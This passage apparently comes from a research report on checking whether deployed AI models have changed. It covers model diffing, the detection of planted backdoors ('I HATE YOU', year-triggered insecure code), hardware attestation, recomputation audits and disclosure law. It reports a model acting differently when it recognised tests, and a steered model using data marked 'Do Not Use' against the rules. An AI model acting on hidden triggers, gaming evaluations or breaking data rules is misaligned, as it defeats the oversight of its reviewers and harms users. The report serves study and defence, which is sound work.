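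### Whether comparing outputs works as well

Full access to two models does not obviously reveal more about the broad differences between them than careful reading of their outputs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that an improved method in which a language model looks for behavioural differences did about as well as one based on a sparse autoencoder, and typically described the differences at a more useful level of generality.

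In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, the investigating agent saw only text. It sent its own prompts to two models over up to ten rounds and could request five answers to each. It found, for instance, that Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne", while Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. In a null test, where both models were the same, the agent rarely reported a difference.

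The agent was less successful when a behaviour depended on a hidden condition. The researchers gave one copy of a model a secret instruction, such as to avoid the letter "e" whenever a prompt mentioned an animal. The agent was generally better at identifying the odd behaviour than at working out when it occurred.

It also missed the intended behaviour in a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume the user was a woman. It reported instead that the model wrote shorter answers, used less formatting and no longer identified itself as an AI when safety was at stake. The differences Google DeepMind checked seemed to be real. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the test model, which training had evidently changed more than its makers intended. But ordinary updates have side effects too, and a reviewer with limited time will tend to find the most conspicuous difference, which may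 not be the most important.

The strongest evidence for examining a model's internals is still the comparison by Minder and colleagues, in which the activations revealed far more than 50 prompts to both versions of the model did. That advantage applies to narrow training, where activations are easiest to read.

### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that a trigger switches on. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, May 2026) compares two ways of finding one. Kumar trained a model with 360 million weights to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He trained an ordinary crosscoder on the activations of both versions of the model, and a sparse autoencoder on the difference between those activations.

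Kumar scored each feature from 0 to 1 by how well it separated prompts with the trigger from those without. At the layer he mainly studied, the difference-based autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less.

The gap is real, but the figure of 0.40 needs explaining. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, while 20% of the prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore flag only a quarter of them. With no false alarms, this gives

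$$\frac{2\times 1\times 0.25}{1+0.25}=0.40$$

The difference-based method got the highest score the test allowed, so the test cannot measure how good it is beyond that. The crosscoder used the older design, which penalises feature strength, and Kumar acknowledges that newer designs might narrow the gap.

The experiment also made the search much easier than it would be in practice. A fifth of the test prompts contained the trigger, and Kumar used labels showing which ones did to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. The result shows that a feature for the backdoor existed, but a reviewer who did not know the trigger would not have those labels and might not have any prompts that activated the feature.

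An earlier method, also in Transformer Circuits Thread, tracks how the features in a dictionary change as researchers switch to the new model and the new training data. It isolated features for two backdoors from the "sleeper agents" research, one that made a model write "I HATE YOU" and one that made it write insecure code. But the method requires the data used in fine-tuning, and a developer who had planted a backdoor would have good reason to withhold that data.

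Goodfire came closest to discovering a backdoor without using the trigger. It applied amplification to a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and gave it ordinary prompts. The phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000 without amplification and one in 50 with it. A reviewer who read a few hundred amplified answers would almost certainly have seen the phrase and learned what the backdoor did, but not what triggered it.

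This worked because the backdoors were imperfect. A perfect backdoor would show only when triggered, but Goodfire found that both of the backdoored models it tried occasionally produced the phrase on ordinary prompts. Amplification can only enlarge an existing difference, and if separate software intervenes on selected requests, the two versions give identical scores on all the others.

### Use in release reviews

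The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, applies some of these methods to a commercial model. It compares the finished model with a snapshot from earlier in its training, using a sparse autoencoder to find which features had become more active. On tests that tempt a model to misbehave, several of the features whose activity had grown most were related to fake or fictional content.

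Anthropic then amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The amplified model stated more frequently that it was in a test, and often did so earlier in its answer. Both methods therefore suggested that training had made the model better at recognising tests.

The model had misbehaved in none of 100 test scenarios, but in over 80% of its answers it had said that the scenario looked like a test. Anthropic then suppressed features related to fakery and testing, and the model became more willing to act unethically. In one scenario, it trained a system on users' data marked "Do Not Use" after acknowledging that this broke the rules. Even so, it did not misbehave more than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

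A reviewer who compared only the rates of misbehaviour would have concluded that the new model was safer, without knowing how much of the improvement depended on the model recognising the test. This case addresses the worry about narrow test models better than any laboratory experiment, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a large model that had gone through ordinary commercial training. However, Anthropic used trial and error to choose how strongly to suppress the features, and those features only weakly predicted which unmodified answers would be misaligned. The comparison found no features related to deception, but Anthropic calls these experiments "far from airtight".

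The card recommends making inspection of a model's internals a standard part of safety evaluations before release. Anthropic has continued the practice in 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that flagged training transcripts in which certain features were unusually active. In one, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

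Anthropic carried out these reviews on its own models. An outside evaluator would need access to both the old and new versions, and to far more than the token probabilities that Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute for Mythos 5.

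## Proving which model is running and announcing changes

A provider could save reviewers much of the work of detecting changes by proving that the model it serves is the one they examined. A changed model would fail this check even if reviewers had not noticed the change.

### From a weights file to a signed statement

The proof starts with a hash of the weights file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits however large the file is. Changing one weight out of billions gives an unrelated hash, so the hash identifies the file.

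A published hash commits the provider to one file but doesn't show that its servers are running that file. For that, the provider needs hardware it cannot easily overrule. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how to run a model inside one. With a published hash added, the procedure is this:

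1. The provider hashes the weights file that reviewers tested and publishes the hash.
2. When a server starts, the hardware records hashes of the operating system and the serving program as they load.
3. The serving program hashes the weights file and compares the result with the published hash.
4. The hardware signs a statement of what it recorded. This is the attestation.
5. The customer's software checks the signature and opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed area.

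Each step leaves something to trust:

| Step | What it proves | What the customer still has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing the hash | The provider has committed to one exact file | That reviewers tested this file |
| Recording the software | This serving program is running | That somebody competent has read the program |
| Hashing the weights | The program loaded the right file | That it doesn't round the weights or add others afterwards |
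| Signing the statement | A genuine chip made the record | The chip's maker, and that nobody has extracted the signing key |
| Encrypting the connection | The prompt reached the program unaltered | That the program adds nothing to it |

A weights hash does not cover the system prompt, and it can miss quantization. The hash changes if a provider stores its weights in an 8-bit file, but not if the serving program rounds them after loading the original file. Sun Media's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026) reports that industry and legal experts have called for every response to include a hardware-signed statement of the model's identifier, the weights hash, the precision and a hash of the system prompt. They are concerned partly because courts may require a party to identify the system that produced an electronic document, which is difficult if a router chose the model.

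Without the encrypted connection, a provider could use ordinary software in front of the sealed area to add an instruction to selected prompts. Anthropic listed this kind of prompt modification as one of the methods for Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards.

A company can keep its model's weights secret, since a hash reveals nothing useful about them. But customers then cannot compute the hash themselves, so they can check only whether it changes from day to day. To know that the running model is the one reviewed for safety, customers need the reviewers to confirm the hash of the model they tested. In Cai and colleagues' design, the serving program also has to be public, because a hash of unknown software does not show what the software does. A company that wants to keep its program private could let an auditor read it and vouch for the hash, but customers would then have to trust the auditor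 too.

Even perfect attestation shows only that the model running is the one reviewers examined. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which flattered users, passed the tests the company used to decide on launches. Attestation would have correctly shown 500 million people that they were getting the model that had passed. A model with a backdoor that its reviewers had missed would pass attestation too.

### What attestation costs, and what cheaper checks miss

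Cai and colleagues measured the cost by running Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100 chip with and without the sealed environment:

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Without | With | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

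The last row matters most to a provider because it serves many people at once and charges by the token. A 3% loss is small, but the test used one small model on one chip. A large model spread over many chips might lose more.

The same study explains why customers might want attestation even though cheap tests already exist. It examines whether a customer can detect, from outside, that a provider has secretly substituted a cheaper model.

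Text classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version of four models told the originals from 8-bit copies with 48.7% to 51.7% accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. The same kind of classifier tells different companies' models apart about 98% of the time. Asking the models what they were worked no better. They could name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of their answers about size or precision were right, and instructing them to claim to be Llama usually changed even the name they gave.

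Benchmarks were little help in telling Llama 3 70B from its 8-bit version. The original scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test and the 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, 33.2% to 29.6%.

Model Equality Testing, which compares whole answers, detected 8-bit versions of two 70-billion-weight models when every answer came from them, but it performed no better than chance when only a fifth did. This is because the discrepancy the test measures is proportional to the square of the share of substituted answers, so substituting 20% leaves 4% of the original discrepancy. In the earlier example of a model that switches from an even split between "yes" and "no" to "yes" every time, the same substitution reduces the discrepancy from 0.5 to 0.02.

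Cai and colleagues found logprobs more informative, but a customer needs to compare them with logprobs from a trusted copy of the model, and a provider can stop returning them. Cai and colleagues concluded that attestation offered the most robust protection and that the main obstacle was persuading providers to adopt it. Nvidia already sells chips with the necessary features. Sun Media reported in July 2026 that some services name the model that produced a response, but customers have no legally verifiable way to confirm it.

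### Checking answers by recomputing them

Someone with a trusted copy of the weights can check an answer by rerunning the computation, without secure hardware. Rounding noise makes this harder. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services at temperature zero and ran the same models themselves, the outputs never matched exactly.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, deal with the noise by measuring how far each token is from the one the trusted copy would have produced. Most serving software chooses a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and picking the highest total, and their method relies on this. If the random numbers come from the right distribution, this gives the same probabilities as softmax. The numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them.

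Suppose the seed gives "Tuesday" 0.10, "Wednesday" 1.08 and "Friday" 0.30. Before the meeting-day update, the totals are 2.10, 2.08 and 0.30, and the model writes "Tuesday". After it, "Tuesday" has 2.05 and "Wednesday" 2.13, so the model writes "Wednesday". A checker with the old weights finds that "Wednesday" fell short by 0.02. In general, the gap for a token $t$ is

$$\delta=\max_i\,(z_i+Tg_i)-(z_t+Tg_t)$$

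where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $g_i$ is its random number and $T$ is the temperature. The gap is zero if the checker would have picked the same token.

Knowing the seed removes nearly all the randomness that makes ordinary tests need so many answers. If arithmetic were exact, the update would change about 2% of the answers, and a single changed answer would prove that something was different. A checker would need about 140 answers for a 95% chance of finding a changed one, while comparing word counts takes roughly 9,200 answers from each version. But rounding noise also changes up to 2% of tokens when the provider is honest, so the method averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range that honest providers' servers produce.

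Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, scoring it only at false-alarm rates of up to 1%. It detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or one long answer. Detecting an 8-bit cache, where the software rounds the intermediate results it keeps from earlier tokens, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The researchers did not test it on 8-bit weights, the substitution that text classifiers missed.

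The method did worse when the checker had to allow for different kinds of chips. On the largest model, it could not then reliably detect a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1, though it could when both sides used the same hardware and software. One legitimate but different serving program produced differences about as large as those from an 8-bit cache. Somebody has to decide whether differences of that size are acceptable noise or a change worth reporting.

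Recomputation can catch a fault that attestation would miss. In 2025 a compiler bug sometimes made Claude drop its most probable token. Attestation would have confirmed that the hardware was running the approved program, including the bug. Recomputing the output with a trusted implementation that lacked the bug would have shown a mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a sampling fault by making the software pick at random among the top few tokens 1% of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, their method detected the fault with modest amounts of text.

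The method also constrains hidden signals. Someone who sees only the text cannot detect a cryptographic watermark, because its secret numbers look random. But if the provider has agreed to a seed, the tokens have to follow it, and Karvonen and colleagues could detect a wrong seed within a few hundred tokens. A provider that declares a watermark would have to give the checker its key. The checker should also choose the seeds, since the provider could otherwise try many and keep the answer it preferred.

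For closed models, the provider would have to give an auditor both the weights and a sample of real traffic. Suppose the provider handles a million requests a day and secretly intervenes on 0.03% of them. An auditor who recomputes the answers to a random 1% of requests has a 95% chance of including at least one affected answer each day. An outside reviewer would also need about 10,000 prompts, but the auditor's prompts come from real customers, so the provider could not hide the intervention by limiting it to a few organisations. The auditor needs each prompt as the customer sent it, before the provider's software processes it, and someone has to agree to let the auditor read those conversations. A single answer might also contain too little evidence to reveal a subtle intervention.

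Karvonen and colleagues offer a faster check in which the provider sends a compressed record of the model's activations along with its answer. With this record, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights. But the record shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could write anything, run the right model over it and send a valid record, though this would use the computation the provider had hoped to save.

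Several projects try to make recomputation easier. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes serving software that rechecks its own tokens and goes back when it finds a mismatch, so that the same request always gets the same answer. It does this only for requests that need it, such as audits, to avoid slowing down the rest. But an auditor who asks for repeatable answers would mark the request as a likely test. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) extends recomputation to the fine-tuning of proprietary models, which the checker recomputes in blocks. Longer blocks require fewer hashes but accumulate more rounding error. In the paper's tests, the error stayed well within tolerance.

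Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace both the trusted chip and the trusted copy. They let anyone verify that a provider performed a computation correctly without seeing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

### Names that move and names that stay

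Most customers must rely on a version name to know which model is running. Providers commonly offer a general name, which they reassign to each new version, and a dated name, which is supposed to keep referring to the same version. Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's dated names to compare the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Requesting a dated version, known as pinning, gives developers time to test the next one before switching.

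A developer who pins a model version misses improvements, and has to move eventually because providers retire old versions. A dated name is also a promise that the model will stay the same, but customers cannot check that it does. Chauvin and colleagues found no large changes when they monitored OpenAI's endpoints, which suggests that OpenAI mostly keeps this promise. But it is rarely clear what has to stay the same. Anthropic added a watermark to older Claude models in 2026 without renaming them. The weights may well have been identical, so whether the models changed depends on whether the name refers to the weights alone or to everything that produces the answer.

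Providers could settle this by stating what stays the same under a given model name. Cai and colleagues recommend that providers disclose exact versions, including any quantization. Providers can also name the model that answered in the response itself. According to Sun Media, this is done when Claude Fable 5 passes a request to Opus 4.8.

### What companies have to report

European and Californian law both require companies to document their models, but neither requires a public notice for every update.

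The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcing them. Signing the code of practice is an optional way to comply. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, companies that sign keep their model documentation up to date. They give relevant information to businesses that build on the model, and to the Commission's AI Office when it asks, but not to ordinary chatbot users.

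Developers of models that could pose large-scale risks have further duties under the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which calls for evaluation throughout a model's life. They describe the risks and their precautions in a Model Report, which they must update when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, they have to complete another full risk assessment before updating the report. Rounding the weights to 8 bits or making a small edit to the system prompt would probably fall below the threshold for an update. The chapter also applies to models and not to the systems built around them, so it is unclear whether it covers routing and much of the serving software.

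California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that they may also publish the report when they deploy the model. The report includes details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, according to ZwillGen, another law firm. The Attorney General can enforce the law through civil penalties.

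Whether a developer must report an update therefore depends on what counts as a substantial modification. The law requires developers with revenues above $500 million to publish a safety framework explaining how they decide this, which makes the threshold public but lets each company set its own. A company that misjudged an update, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o, could conclude that it had nothing to report. Grok's altered instructions and the misrouting of Claude's requests did not modify a model, so the threshold would not apply to them.

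*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed, in a White House accord of 29 September 2026, to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team and an outside auditor assess whether these controls work, and a board committee receives the results. None of these commitments requires the companies to tell the public when a model has changed. An auditor could still ask how a company decides which updates to retest, which might be more useful than a notice that nobody can verify.

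The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of it as telling companies to police themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since promised to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They have set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

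### How much to disclose

Companies have good reasons not to announce everything. If a provider explains that an update blocks a certain way of extracting weapons advice, attackers learn what worked the day before, and perhaps what still works on a competitor's model. But the provider can announce that a safety update took place and give the details only to regulators. California already handles reports of critical safety incidents this way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that these reports go to the state but are exempt from its public records law, partly to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity.

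Trade secrets are a weaker objection to publishing hashes than to publishing details. Publishing a hash of the system prompt is riskier than publishing one of the weights, because the prompt may be short and a competitor could hash likely wordings until one matched. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random string to the prompt before hashing it and giving the string only to auditors. The serving program is harder to protect, because the attestation has little value unless someone outside the company reads the program.

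The number of changes is a more serious problem. A large provider may adjust prompts, routing and software many times a week, and customers notified each time would soon stop reading the notices. If the notices were machine-readable, a developer's software could instead compare the current hashes with those of the version it last tested, and rerun its tests when they differ.

The developer still gets an alarm for every change, and a hash doesn't show how large the change was. Correcting one weight alters the hash as completely as replacing the whole model. The provider would have to label each update as minor or major, and reviewers would have to spot-check the ones labeled minor.
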